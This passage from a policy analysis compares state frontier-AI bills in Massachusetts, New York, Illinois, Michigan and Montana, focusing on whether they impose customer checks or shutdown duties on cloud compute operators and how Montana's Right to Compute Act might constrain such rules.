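The Massachusetts committee that handled S.37 reported a replacement, S.2630, on 16 October 2025. S.2630 keeps S.37's title and its fund for AI businesses but replaces nearly everything else with the text of SB 53 (Massachusetts Legislature, 2025). The new chapter has the same name as SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act. It regulates frontier developers, gives the Attorney General the role that California gave its Office of Emergency Services, and proposes a public cluster called MassCompute in place of CalCompute. It imposes no duties on companies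 that rent out computing.

Newsom signed SB 53 on 29 September, and the committee's draft was filed nine days later, on 8 October. The committee replaced one California text with another, and the newer one had no operators' duties to copy, so the committee probably didn't weigh those duties and reject them.

In *Massachusetts Senate Committee Advances Five AI Regulation Bills* (2025), the committee's chair, Senator Michael Moore, called the package "reasonable, common-sense regulations" that would protect residents while keeping the state's economy innovative. His description is consistent with a preference for the lighter California law, but it doesn't explain why the operators' duties were dropped. Massachusetts could have added section 22604's checks to SB 53's rules, because the two apply to different companies.

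S.2630 had not passed either. BillTrack50 still listed it as in committee in July 2026. A later Massachusetts House amendment, *Amendment #166 to H5562*, also uses SB 53's wording to define a frontier developer.

### New York, Illinois and Michigan

The frontier-AI laws that other states have passed regulate the companies that train models. New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education Act, or RAISE Act, was the first after California's. As the legislature passed it in 2025, the act applied to a "large developer". The National Law Review's *New York Passes the Responsible AI Safety and Education Act* (2025) defines this as a person that has trained at least one frontier model and spent over $100 million on computing to train such models. The act would therefore not have applied to a company that only rents out machines, however many frontier developers it served.

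The first version of the RAISE Act would still have covered some of the little-known developers that worried supporters of customer checks. Larkspur, the hypothetical startup, would have become a large developer under that version once it finished its $144 million training run, but its revenue is too low for SB 53's main duties to apply.

New York has since amended the act. MultiState's *State AI Safety Laws Expand as Illinois Adopts Third-Party Oversight* describes the California, New York and Illinois measures as having nearly identical definitions, requirements and enforcement. If New York now uses SB 53's revenue test, Larkspur would avoid the heaviest duties there too. Under either version of the act, the state would not have known that Larkspur was training a model unless Larkspur told it.

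Illinois's SB 315 follows the same pattern. Schweikert (2026) reported in Capitol News Illinois in May that the state Senate had passed the bill, which its supporters modeled on the California and New York laws. The legislature then finished passing it. MultiState, writing before Governor JB Pritzker had signed the bill, highlighted one addition, a requirement that large frontier developers get an independent audit. The audit examines the developer, so a cloud company would have no duty of its own under that provision.

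A second Illinois bill, SB 3312, the *AI Safety Measures Act*, also concerns developers. Its synopsis lists published safety frameworks, incident reports to the state's emergency management agency and civil penalties. The Senate sent the bill back to its Assignments Committee on 22 May 2026. Michigan's HB 4668 also appears to focus on large developers, so it probably would not bind a company that only rents out computing power.

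According to MultiState, OpenAI has endorsed the framework these states share as the basis for a national standard, an approach it calls "reverse federalism". The framework omits customer checks, so states that copy it omit them too. A state that wanted them would have to write its own clause or take one from a vetoed bill.

### Montana's shutdown duty

Montana instead limited what government can do about computing. Senator Daniel Zolnikov introduced SB 212 on 24 January 2025, and the governor signed it on 16 April, according to Montana Free Press' *2025 Capitol Tracker* (2025). The act declares a right to own and use "computational resources", a term broad enough to include both pocket calculators and data centers.

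The Montana Legislature's *Right to Compute Act* (2025) originally included a shutdown duty. Under the first version, anyone using an AI system to control critical infrastructure had to be able to disable that control and return the facility to human operators "within a reasonable amount of time". The user also had to test a plan for running the facility without AI and consider what a shutdown might disrupt.

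Montana's first version would have worked quite differently from section 22604, although the two duties sound similar. If a water company let an AI system adjust its pumps and ran the system on machines rented from a cloud company, Montana's first version would have required the water company to be able to switch the AI off and keep the water flowing with staff at the controls. It would have required nothing of the cloud company. Section 22604 would have placed its duty on the cloud company, but only if the water company used enough computing to train a frontier model, and running pumps would never take that much.

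The two duties also guard against different dangers. Montana's drafters were concerned with an AI system that fails while in use. The organization that has to stop it knows what the system does and is the first to suffer if it goes wrong. SB 1047 would have required a cloud operator to be able to stop someone else's work, possibly before the model was finished and without knowing what it could do.

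Zolnikov himself requested the amendment that replaced "shutdown capabilities" with "a risk management policy" in the Montana bill's title. The enacted law requires a reasonable policy that takes account of a recognized standard, such as the National Institute of Standards and Technology's AI risk framework. A plan prepared under federal requirements also meets this requirement.

The change made the duty much weaker. The law doesn't require the policy to include a way to switch the AI off, and it requires the policy only "after deploying the system", so the AI can be running the facility before anyone has written one. The duty also now covers only systems that make or substantially influence a "consequential decision", a phrase the law doesn't define. The law sets no penalty for violations.

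### Would a right to compute prevent customer checks?

Under Montana's act, government may restrict the private ownership or use of computing for lawful purposes only where the restriction is "demonstrably necessary and narrowly tailored to fulfill a compelling government interest". This test applies to restrictions that infringe rights to property and free expression, and is close to strict scrutiny, the most demanding standard American courts apply to laws that limit constitutional rights.

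The act restricts only the state of Montana and its local governments. A cloud company in Montana can still choose to check its customers and refuse those it distrusts. The act also does not stop other states from regulating clusters within their borders.

The act might not stop Montana's own legislature from imposing similar duties either. One legislature normally cannot prevent the next from passing a conflicting statute, so a later Montana law modeled on section 22604 could override the act. An opponent of that law would have to argue that the right comes from the state constitution, as the legislature claimed in the act's findings, and a court would decide that for itself. The act is more likely to matter to agencies, cities and counties. Its place in the state code supports this, since the Montana Legislature's *Infrastructure controlled by critical artificial intelligence system* (2025)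 appears in a chapter on state agency actions affecting private property.

If a Montana county required operators of large clusters to identify their customers, a customer turned away for refusing to answer would have a plausible complaint under the act. The act counts a "condition" on the use of computing as a government action, and it protects not only an owner but also the owner's "invitees", who might include paying customers. The county could argue that the requirement restricts nobody, since any customer who answers can still get the machines. An order to shut down a customer's computing would be a much clearer restriction than a requirement that the operator be able to do so.

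If the act applied, the county would have a good argument on two of the test's requirements, compelling interest and narrow tailoring. Preventing mass casualties is surely a compelling interest, and the act's preamble acknowledges concern that some uses of powerful computing pose a high risk to public safety. The enacted version dropped wording that had limited compelling interests to public health or safety, so the county could also cite the threat from foreign governments. A threshold as high as section 22604's would help show narrow tailoring because it affects so few customers.

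The county would have the most trouble proving that the checks are "demonstrably necessary." The California committees' analyses of SB 1047 gave no example of the misuse that customer checks were meant to prevent. A legislature can usually act on a plausible danger without such proof, but Montana's test requires more. The county would also find it difficult to show that public safety depends on checks so mild that they let every customer proceed.
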